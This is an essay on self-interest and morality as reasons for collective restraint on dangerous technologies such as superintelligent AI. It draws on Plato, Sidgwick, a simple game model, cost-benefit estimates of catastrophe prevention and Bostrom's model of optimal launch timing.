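# Self-interest and morality as reasons for collective restraint on dangerous technologies

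## Two kinds of reason for holding back

Collective restraint on a technology means that several states, firms or other actors hold back from developing or using it, usually on condition that the others do the same. People argue for such restraint when a technology could cause a catastrophe, and they give two kinds of reason. One concerns the danger to the parties who would have to hold back, and the other concerns what those parties owe to others. Speakers often use both in the same speech to support the same demand, but the two rest on different assumptions, so one can be mistaken even if the other is sound.

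A recent proposal to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, contains both kinds of reason. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large risks from new technologies, organised the proposal, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it on 22 October. The one-sentence text, as given by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable.

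The argument from self-interest is that people who know the technology well think it might kill everyone, including those who are building it and those who govern them, so they should stop for their own sake. One signatory, Mark Beall, wrote that when researchers warn of extinction "prudence demands we listen". The moral argument is that people are bearing a risk they didn't choose. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore combined the two arguments, calling the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral".

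The two conditions for lifting the prohibition divide along much the same line. Scientific agreement on safety would remove most of the argument from survival. The demand for public buy-in would remain even then, because it concerns who may decide for whom. (It has a prudential side too, since people who can refuse can also protect their jobs and liberties.)

A prudential reason rests on the interests of the person, state or group that is to act on it. A moral reason rests on what the actor owes to others, or on what is valuable, whether or not the actor gains. Philosophers call both kinds "pro tanto", meaning that they count in favour of an action to some extent but can be outweighed by stronger reasons. This matters because restraint always means giving something up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues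 draft a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computing power used to train AI and require inspection of AI chips. They argue mostly from survival, holding that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. But they also list the treaty's drawbacks: useful AI would go unbuilt, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might take secrets, industry would suffer losses, and the risk of authoritarian rule would rise somewhat.

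### Justifying, motivating and explaining restraint

There are three separate questions about restraint: whether there is good reason for it, what would move people to accept it, and why it came about in the cases where it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference between the first two with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which would justify it, but the government may introduce it because a few ministers have money in a firm whose low-sugar drinks would benefit. The ministers' motive lowers our opinion of them, but it doesn't make the tax any less justified.

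What explains an act can differ from both what justifies it and what motivates it. Othello's motive for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. She was not unfaithful, so nothing justifies the killing, and his belief that she was explains it. The same could be true of a treaty. Suppose a state signs a halt on a weapon because it thinks its rival is far ahead, when the rival in fact has nothing. The danger of the weapon justifies the halt, the wish to stop the rival motivates it, and an intelligence service's mistake explains it.

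People who argue about restraint often take evidence on one of these questions as evidence on another. According to Hardin, the institute's poll found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. This is evidence of acceptance, but it doesn't show whether respondents feared for themselves, feared for their grandchildren or objected on principle, or whether they were right. Similarly, if states sign a treaty purely out of self-interest, that is no evidence against the moral case for signing it.

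A dispute about justification also bears on any risk nobody has measured. Bernard Williams imagined someone who orders a gin and tonic and is given a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Objectivists say he has no reason to drink it, since reasons depend on the facts alone, while perspectivists say he does, because his belief that it is a gin and tonic is reasonable. If superintelligence would in fact turn out harmless, a strict objectivist would have to say that its apparent danger was never a reason to hold back. In practice, nearly everyone who argues about catastrophic risk reasons as a perspectivist, from probabilities that reflect what people know at the time. The model below also uses such probabilities.

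### Whose interest?

The meaning of "self-interest" depends on whose interest it is. For a single person, a halt lowers the chance of dying in a catastrophe but may forgo benefits that AI might bring within that person's lifetime. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so a disaster that kills a billion people costs it no more than an ordinary bankruptcy. A state considers its citizens' lives, but also its position among other states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so the country would sacrifice a lot for a short delay. If self-interest means the interest of everyone now alive, national leads no longer matter, because any country's gain in position is offset by another's loss. This still leaves out people not yet born.

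The same consideration can be moral for one actor and prudential for another. An engineer who gives up a well-paid post at a laboratory to protect her compatriots acts on a moral reason. If her government closes the laboratory to protect the same people, its reason is prudential, because they are the group it acts for. The word "we" can obscure which group is meant. "We will not survive this" may be true of humanity, but humanity as a whole does not sign treaties, and the minister or chief executive who has to decide answers to a much smaller group.

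### Two tests

Two questions help to sort the arguments. The first, which can be called the outsider test, is whether an argument would still hold if the harm fell only on others. The second, which can be called the ring test after a story that Glaucon tells in Plato's *Republic*, is whether it would still hold if the actor could cheat safely.

Glaucon puts to Socrates, for him to answer, the common opinion that justice began as a bargain. People would like to wrong others and escape punishment, but they fear being wronged even more. Since most of them cannot wrong others without being wronged themselves, they agree not to wrong one another. This is already a theory of collective restraint. Glaucon then tells the story of the shepherd Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. He says that a just man and an unjust man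 would behave alike if each had such a ring. To find out whether anyone values justice for itself, he argues, we must imagine a just man who gets no reward for it, not even a good name.

Glaucon's claim is about motivation, since he predicts what people with rings would do. The ring can also be used more narrowly to test justification, by removing punishment and reputation and seeing which reasons are left. Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy of 1785 has a less fanciful example, which the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty* reprints. A shopkeeper does not overcharge inexperienced customers. Duty requires this, but where trade is brisk a prudent merchant would keep a fixed price anyway, so his honesty does not reveal his reason. If the shop were on a road where no customer ever returned and no gossip spread, the prudential reason would be gone but the duty would remain. Similarly, when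 a government complies with a treaty while under constant inspection, its compliance does not reveal whether it acts from prudence or duty.

The essay *Why Should I Care About Morality?* applies both tests in a single case. Gyges can collect £10 by pressing a button that kills someone else, and he cannot be punished for pressing it or rewarded for refraining. Any reason he still has not to press it must be a moral one.

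A reason for holding back from a dangerous technology can pass one test and fail the other. A ring that hides its wearer from inspectors does not protect him from an accident in his own laboratory. So if a project is dangerous enough to the actor running it, the reason to stop passes the ring test, even though it is purely prudential and fails the outsider test. A duty not to endanger strangers passes both tests, while some prudential reasons fail both. For example, the fear that others will abandon an agreement if they see it broken gives no reason to comply to someone they cannot see.

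Conscience complicates the distinction between self-interest and morality, because a person who cheats unseen may still suffer enough remorse that honesty would have been in their interest. Henry Sidgwick took this seriously in *Methods of Ethics*, the major work of Victorian utilitarianism, but did not think remorse was enough to make duty and interest always coincide. Soldiers and adherents of persecuted religions have gone to certain and painful deaths that they could have avoided with little loss even of reputation. Their choice was self-interested only if remorse would have made the whole rest of their lives worthless, and Sidgwick found that assumption extravagant. He thought duty and interest would coincide completely only in something like a Utopia where the law matched morality and every offence was discovered.

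### When the two conflict

That left Sidgwick with a problem he never solved. He thought it self-evidently reasonable to aim at the happiness of all. But he also thought that the difference between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", because each of us has a concern with our own existence that we do not have with anyone else's. He could not see how to prove to an egoist that this difference should not determine what to aim at. Sidgwick concluded that the only rational way to persuade an egoist is to show him that he will be happiest if he serves everyone's happiness. This would be true if a just God rewarded virtue, but Sidgwick found no clear intuition that such a God exists. When the two aims really conflict, then, practical reason is "divided against itself", and what a person does depends on which group of non-rational impulses is stronger.

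Philosophers have not settled whether morality overrides self-interest or the other way round, a problem they call the dualism of practical reason. Copp (2009), in *The Ring of Gyges*, argues that neither overrides the other. Case, in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, rejects that view.

This worry applies less to states and firms than it first seems. Sidgwick's egoist has a strong case because he has his own life to live, and its quality matters to him as no other life's does. A state has no such life, only the interests of the people it acts for, and a minister who puts those interests first is already fulfilling a duty to others. The conflict is then between a duty to citizens and a duty to everyone else, which moral argument can at least address. The practical difficulty remains, because a government that considers only its own citizens may have good prudential reasons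 to go ahead with a dangerous technology when the world has good moral reasons to want it to stop.

### A model with two thresholds

A small model shows where that happens. Each of N actors either goes ahead with a technology or holds back. Going ahead brings an actor a gain b and adds a small probability r of a shared catastrophe, in which every actor would lose L. The actors are alike and the small risks add up, so if k of them go ahead, the probability of catastrophe is k × r.

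An actor that goes ahead gains b and raises its own expected loss by rL, whatever the others do. It therefore gains by holding back, even alone, if b is less than rL, the individual threshold. If all N actors go ahead, each ends up with b − NrL, and if none does, each ends up with zero. They therefore all gain by holding back together if b is less than NrL, the joint threshold.

Suppose there are five actors, with a 1% risk for each that goes ahead and a loss of 200, measured in the same unit as the gain. The individual threshold is 1% of 200, or 2. The joint threshold is five times that, or 10.

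| Gain b | Effect on an actor of going ahead, whatever the others do | Result for each if all go ahead | Self-interest favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −9 | holding back, even alone |
| 6 | +4 | −4 | a joint halt, and cheating on it |
| 12 | +10 | +2 | going ahead together |

With a gain of 1, nobody needs a treaty. Each actor that understands the risk stops for its own sake, even if it could continue undetected, because it would lose by continuing. The danger is that an actor may not understand the risk. One that estimates it at a tenth of its true size will go ahead.

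A gain of 6 produces a collective action problem, because each actor does best by going ahead but all are worse off if everyone does. Going ahead makes each actor 4 better off whatever the others do. If all five go ahead, each ends at −4, while an actor that holds back as the other four proceed ends at −8. Scher and colleagues describe the present AI race in these terms, and cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because superintelligence would come without him anyway. In this range a halt is in everyone's interest, but each party would prefer to free-ride by going ahead while the others hold back. Moral reasons can partly replace inspection here. An actor that went ahead alone would gain 4 and impose an expected loss of 2 on each of the other four, or 8 in all. If it gave their losses the same weight as its own, it would hold back even without inspection.

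At a gain of 12 each, all five do better by going ahead, even after counting the 5% chance of disaster, so concern for their own survival no longer supports a halt. Only concern for people outside the group, or for future people, can do that. The five together come out 10 ahead, so the expected harm to outsiders exceeds the group's whole gain if outsiders would lose more than 200 in total in a catastrophe, which is the loss to a single member. Whether the group owes outsiders that much consideration is a moral question, and the duties to future people that might answer it need a separate argument.

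Adding the risks together is a fair approximation when r is small, since five independent risks of 1% combine to 4.9% rather than 5%. It is misleading when each risk is 10%. The first actor to go ahead then raises the probability of disaster by ten percentage points, but the fifth raises it by only about six and a half, because the other four may well cause a disaster anyway. An actor that expects the others to race therefore has less to lose by joining them.

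Equality among the actors matters more. Suppose that one leader stands to gain 6 and the other four only 1 each. The four hold back with or without a treaty, so the leader has nothing to gain by signing one. It gets 4 by going ahead alone and zero by signing. But its project harms the others by a total of 8, and if they paid it between 4 and 8 to stop, all five would be better off. Richer models of rival states start from such differences and from what each state knows about the others.

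## How much protection the safety of living people justifies

The model with two thresholds counted losses and gains in the same unit but didn't specify how to compare deaths with money. Governments make this comparison whenever they decide whether a crash barrier or a pollution limit is worth its cost. Some economists and philosophers have applied the same cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes that could kill most of humanity. They conclude that rich countries should spend far more on prevention than they do, even if only people now alive count.

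### The price of a small risk

The calculation starts from the value of a statistical life, the sum a government is willing to spend to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe how American agencies arrive at it. Researchers ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of dying this year by a small amount, often one in 10,000, or infer this from what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 for a one-in-10,000 reduction, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

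This figure is a price for small risks spread over many people. It doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for $11.8 million, or that people would pay a hundred times as much to escape a risk a hundred times as large, since many of them don't have $118,000. Arguments about catastrophe have to apply the figure to these larger risks.

### Jones's calculation

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit that risk. Many experts think advanced AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade or two, so Jones, a Stanford economist, suggests that a comparable expense might be reasonable. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount for Covid. In an earlier study, he and two colleagues estimated that society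 would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, based on an early assumption that it would kill 0.44% of people.

He then uses the value of a statistical life, which he rounds to $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The amount can exceed a year's income because death would take away the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year.

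That would be the price of removing the whole risk for certain. Jones builds a model to find out how much to spend when money removes only part of the risk. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety, and spending on safety lowers the chance of a single extinction event at the end of a period. The person should spend on safety until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival that dollar could buy.

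In the baseline case the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and the event, if it happens, comes after ten years. Money can remove at most half the risk, and spending one entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. If the country spends g years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk in per cent is therefore

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^g

Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. This makes g equal to 1.58 and leaves a risk of 0.67%. The answer changes as follows when he alters one assumption at a time.

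| Change to the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One generation of descendants counts | 29.5 |

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2% and the other values from similarly wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. One percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

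Of these results, only the last row of the table counts future generations. For that row, Jones adds as many future people as are alive now and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American. Adding these people to the simulations raises the average from 8.1% to 18.4%.

The arithmetic is flawed, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending a year's GDP costs each person about $85,000. In the baseline case it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and at $10 million per life that reduction is worth only $25,000. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce the risk most, cost more than twice what the reduction is worth. The model apparently justifies such spending because it includes the protection from ten years of payments but the cost of only one.

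If the cost covers all ten years, no spending is justified in the baseline case, and some is justified in only a minority of the simulated cases. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes justified once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though these estimates do not refer to the next decade alone.

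The correction also makes descendants more important. At a risk of 1%, counting one generation of them raises optimal spending from nothing to about 5% of GDP a year. On these numbers, only concern for descendants justifies any spending, though Jones presents it as an addition to a case that self-interest has already made.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to be certain of avoiding an AI catastrophe. The planner would give up at least 10%, even if the risk were only about 1%, the low figure they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But this is the value of complete safety, which no known programme can deliver. The result also doesn't isolate the interest of people now alive, because the payments never end.

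### A budget for preventing catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley start from particular measures and their costs. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if it is constant. World population should stay below nine billion until 2035, so each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe by then is at least five ninths of 1.85%, or about 1%. An American's chance of dying in a car accident over the same decade is about a tenth of that.

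The measures include prototype vaccines, a system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost about $320 billion over ten years and round this up to $400 billion. They then estimate the benefit to the United States:

1. The measures lower the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
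2. This lowers each American's risk of death by five ninths as much, or about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Since the benefit may come only after ten years, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to living Americans. Their share of the benefit is worth $517 billion, which alone exceeds the programme's cost. The paper calls the assumptions behind this figure very cautious. If the measures cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is worth $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

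The programme costs about 0.13% of GDP a year, which is small beside the sums that Jones discusses. Before discounting, it costs $2.2 million for each American life saved, whereas in Jones's baseline case even the first dollars spent save lives at about $25 million each. Both calculations put an American's risk of dying in a catastrophe at roughly 1% and use ordinary values of life, so the main disagreement is about how much safety money can buy.

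The crucial figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence, and think it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their argument is firmer for pandemics. Covid cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures cost. Those measures account for over nine tenths of the budget, so most of the programme can be justified without forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe. There is no such record for AI, so the case for spending $10 billion on AI safety and governance depends on judgement alone.

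Ord also pointed out that a government can buy parts of the programme separately. If the whole is worth only about one and a half times its cost, some parts are probably worth less than they cost, and a government that followed the analysis strictly would leave them out. The authors agreed that this was important, but thought each part would plausibly be worth its cost on less cautious assumptions.

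### Does the longtermist argument ask too much?

Shulman and Thornley offer their calculation as a replacement for a better-known argument from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Many longtermists reason that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley say this argument "overshoots", because if the loss is large enough, even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth almost any sacrifice by people now alive. A government that acted on this might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation. No democratic government could sustain such a policy, because most citizens would stop supporting it.

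They also think the more modest policy would remove almost as much existential risk. The best measures for protecting humanity's future are often good ways to save lives soon, and each further measure achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. A measure that halves the first chance removes half a percentage point. A second measure that then halves the other chance removes only a quarter of a point.

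This reassurance is weakest for restraint. Shulman and Thornley's examples of policies that would burden the present generation include paying researchers to stay away from dangerous technologies, and regulating so cautiously that people miss out on new medicines. If only a long halt would make AI much safer, the cheap measures would achieve far less than a halt, and the two policies would differ a great deal.

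Ord rejected the charge of overshooting, arguing that many moral views treat ending humanity as especially bad without demanding unlimited sacrifice to prevent it. Someone might see humanity as a partnership stretching back 10,000 generations and feel that ours has a special duty not to end it. Someone else might hold that people matter equally whenever they live. That doesn't commit them to vast sacrifices for the future, any more than believing that foreigners have equal worth commits them to giving away everything they own. Moral theories can limit how much we must give up for others, and set a stricter limit on how much a government may force us to give up. Ord proposed increasing spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, and perhaps eventually to 1% of world output.

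The authors replied that they meant only the argument from the number of future lives. They accepted that other arguments don't overshoot, but said that a government can't use these to decide how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to deserve funding. Cost-benefit analysis does add this, since a duty not to bring human history to an end doesn't specify how much to spend. But the analysis gives a definite answer only once someone supplies a figure such as 0.1 percentage points, and that figure is no more certain than the moral premises it replaces.

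Shulman and Thornley leave room for moral concern by counting what citizens are willing to pay to act on it. Refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation would save hardly anyone now living, so an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would justify spending almost nothing on them. But if Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could justifiably spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The US Department of Justice set one precedent when it assessed rules on access for disabled people and counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

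This brings moral reasons into the calculation as preferences. The budget depends on how much citizens care about future people, which may be more or less than morality requires. If they didn't care at all, the budget would be zero, however strong the moral arguments were.

### Uncertain risks and uncertain remedies

In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari raised several doubts about Jones's paper. He pointed out that the survey of AI researchers is disputed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, complained that many of its questions took the perspective of people who expect catastrophe. People also tend to misjudge small probabilities, and their answers shift with the wording. These biases could matter a lot, because in Jones's model the optimal spending is zero if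 the risk is 0.1%.

Uncertainty can also be a reason for caution. Lashkari mentions a rule for people who dislike not knowing the odds, which is to choose the policy that does best under the worst probability they consider credible. Under this rule, a wide range of expert estimates supports more spending than their average does, provided the spending reduces the risk.

It is harder to tell whether spending on safety works for AI than for pandemics. Most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast it develops, so Lashkari doubts that spending on safety can be separated from slowing the technology. The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference where Jones presented the paper, goes further. His *i think we will be ok* argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically, and he thinks AI's economic value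 rules that out. If he is right about the remedy, the cost of safety is mostly the benefits people would forgo, which could be far larger than any research budget.

Some catastrophes also don't fit a method that prices deaths. Lashkari asks about mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few hands, either of which could be disastrous without killing anyone. He and the economist Judith Chevalier question whether the loss from extinction is just the sum of everyone's deaths.

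### Whose safety the budget counts

Both calculations are made for a government that counts all its citizens, which goes far beyond individual self-interest. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the programme costs each American about $1,200 and lowers that person's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points, worth $3,850 at $7 million per life, or about half that after discounting. Someone who cared only about their own safety should therefore vote for a tax to pay for it. But if the same person donated $1,200, they would fund one 330-millionth of the programme and gain extra safety worth about a thousandth of a cent. As Shulman and Thornley note, a safer world is in many people's self-interest, but few people have a self-interested reason to work for one.

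Countries face a milder version of the same problem. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people saves five million lives on average, fewer than 4% of them American. If the cut cost $1 trillion, the United States would gain only $646 billion and should refuse to pay for it alone, even though the world would be saving lives for $200,000 each. Shulman and Thornley propose a coalition that shares the cost.

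Smaller countries have even less reason to act alone. Ord noted that Britain has about a fifth of America's population and, by his estimate, values a statistical life at about a fifth as much. The programme would therefore be worth about $26 billion to Britain but would cost $400 billion.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, thinks Covid is a poor guide because a country that prevents human extinction cannot keep the benefit to itself. During the pandemic, people who stayed at home protected themselves most, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

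Chevalier therefore looks at what governments spend on defence against asteroids. She estimates that American efforts have roughly halved the danger, lowering the chance that an asteroid devastates the country by about 12 in a million over ten years. These efforts cost $3 billion, on a generous estimate. That comes to about $750,000 for each life saved in a population of 340 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

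A low cost per life could mean that deflecting asteroids is cheap. Chevalier's reading is right only if more money would have bought safety at the same rate, which she acknowledges is an assumption. If that assumption is correct, governments are passing up protection that their own standards would justify. Public opposition doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence.

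Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, because a country that ignores AI safety can profit from the technology while others pay to make it safe, whereas nobody profits from leaving an asteroid on course. If the United States restricted its developers, countries that need the economic gains more might take greater risks and undo some of the protection.

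## When self-interest favours taking the risk

The spending estimates of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley count the lives a catastrophe would end, but not the lives the same technology might save. This is a large omission for AI. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, people who hold back from building it will die of causes it would have prevented. Concern for people now alive can then be a reason against restraint.

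The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people now alive could gain on average from launching a superintelligence, even though the launch might kill them all. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A patient with severe heart disease may sensibly accept a high chance of dying on the operating table if success would bring many more years of good health. In Bostrom's comparison, the fatal condition is ordinary mortality, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades.

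Bostrom adopts a narrow person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people already alive. Broader person-affecting views also count effects on people who will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view counts, in addition, the lives of people who would exist only if we make a particular choice. Because everyone has the same prospects in Bostrom's basic model, his calculation can be used both by someone who cares only about their own life and by a planner who cares equally about everyone alive.

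### The simple model

Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

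(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means when x is below about 97%.

The general condition needs four symbols. The yearly risk of death is m0 without superintelligence and m1 after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. Someone with a constant yearly risk m lives another 1/m years on average, so m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. Never launching is therefore worth q0/m0, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. The second is larger when

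x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

If life after the launch is longer but no better than now, this gives the same 97% cutoff. If life is also twice as good, the cutoff rises to 98.6%.

The result doesn't depend entirely on living for centuries. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67%. Few people who work on AI put the risk of extinction that high.

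But people can also wait and take the risk later. A patient who would accept a 97% risk rather than forgo the operation should still wait if a better surgeon is coming next month.

### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction every year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes about two percentage points of risk. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and since the launch had an 80% chance of succeeding, about 2% of people lose the long life they would have had. The two effects nearly cancel, so the best delay is short. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year removes about five points and only about 1.25% of people lose a long life, so waiting is clearly worthwhile.

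The best policy is to wait until the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

where r is the rate at which the risk falls. (If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g), which is close to g when g is small.) The table gives this level and the delay needed to reach it from various starting points.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is | Delay from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 95% |
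|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. The 14.3 is a misprint, which a reader caught by recomputing the figure.) Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. If safety improves quickly, the work is soon done and a long delay is unnecessary. If safety hardly improves, waiting achieves little, and people might as well take the risk while they are alive to benefit.

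The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant 2.5% risk of death each year, which gives the right life expectancy, but most people now alive will die decades from now. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. If the technology's risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using that death rate with some allowance for ageing raises the best delay from eight months to about ten years. This doesn't change the 97% cutoff, which depends only on total life expectancy, but it removes much of the case for hurrying.

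Bostrom makes the basic model more realistic in other ways. Some people care less about years in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 years now and 40 years are worth about 18, so success is no longer a 35-fold gain. Life might also be better after the launch, which favours launching sooner. Finally, most people wouldn't toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, which suggests that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics that doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable.

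The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, for a risk that falls by a tenth each year. The last column gives the highest risk worth taking if safety never improved.

| Assumptions | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Cutoff without progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 97% |
| Future discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 44% |
| Also, life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 72% |
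| Also, extra years matter less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 61% |

Discounting alone more than halves the cutoff, so the 97% figure applies to people who value a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. But even on the last row's assumptions, people who started with a 50% risk would launch when it had fallen to about 21%. Improvements in the quality of life after launch have a limited effect on the cutoff. Even if that life were infinitely good, at this discount rate and pace of progress an immediate launch would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 34%, because a short wait would make people more likely to reach it.

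### Fast development, then a short pause

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Until there is a system capable enough to launch, researchers have to study weaker ones. Once there is one, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress then, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

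In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then by 25% over the next year, and then by 5% a year for five years. This means it falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, then by less than a quarter of what remains over the following five. If the risk is 20% or 50% when the system arrives, the best pause is 1.3 years.

This also gives a reason to reach that stage sooner. Bostrom describes the approach of arriving quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally arrive in ten years, launching it today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and safety improves by 5% a year in the meantime. If nothing speeds up its arrival, the best plan is to pause for about four months when it arrives and launch at a risk of about 8%. If people could have the system immediately,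 the best plan would be to pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10%. They would reach the long life nine years earlier, with an extinction risk roughly two percentage points higher.

Bostrom's advice to hurry depends on guesses about rates of progress. If having the finished system helped researchers less than he expects, speeding up would give up years of preparation. The plan also requires someone to stop at the right moment. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so none could pause for 1.3 years without being overtaken unless its rivals also stopped. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest computing centres were idle. Competition already makes developers hurry, but the pause would need an agreement, so the world could easily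 speed up and then fail to pause.

The length of the pause should also depend on what people learn during it. In another version of the model, nobody knows the true risk, but imperfect tests give some information about it. If the system is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In a different scenario, tests shorten the pause by two years, because a system that keeps passing can launch early. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

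### Conflicts between the old and the young

How long a delay is in someone's interest depends on their age and health. Someone who is old or ill may die during a delay that a healthy young person would almost certainly survive. Under the basic formula, if the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about four months for someone with ten years to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years to live. The true gap is probably wider, because the formula spreads the young person's risk of death evenly over time and so exaggerates what they lose by waiting.

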